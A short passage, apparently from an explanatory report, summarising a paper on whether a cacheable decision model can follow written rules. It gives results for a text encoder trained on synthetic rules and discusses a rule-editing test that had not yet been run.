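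*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* proposes such a test, with deleted and shuffled rules for comparison, but it had not been run as of September 2026. Training the paper's text encoder on synthetic rules produced no clear gain on real rules written by people. On 36 short questions, the encoder chose the right action 50% of the time both before and after training, while a slower model that read the rule and each possible action together scored 86%.

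Of the models trained on programs, the one trained on 100,000 synthetic rules seems most likely to pass the editing test, because it could not fit its training data by memorising a single program. However, those rules were arbitrary combinations of code fragments, with no familiar version that the model could apply instead, whereas the edited addition program differs from a familiar one by only two numbers.
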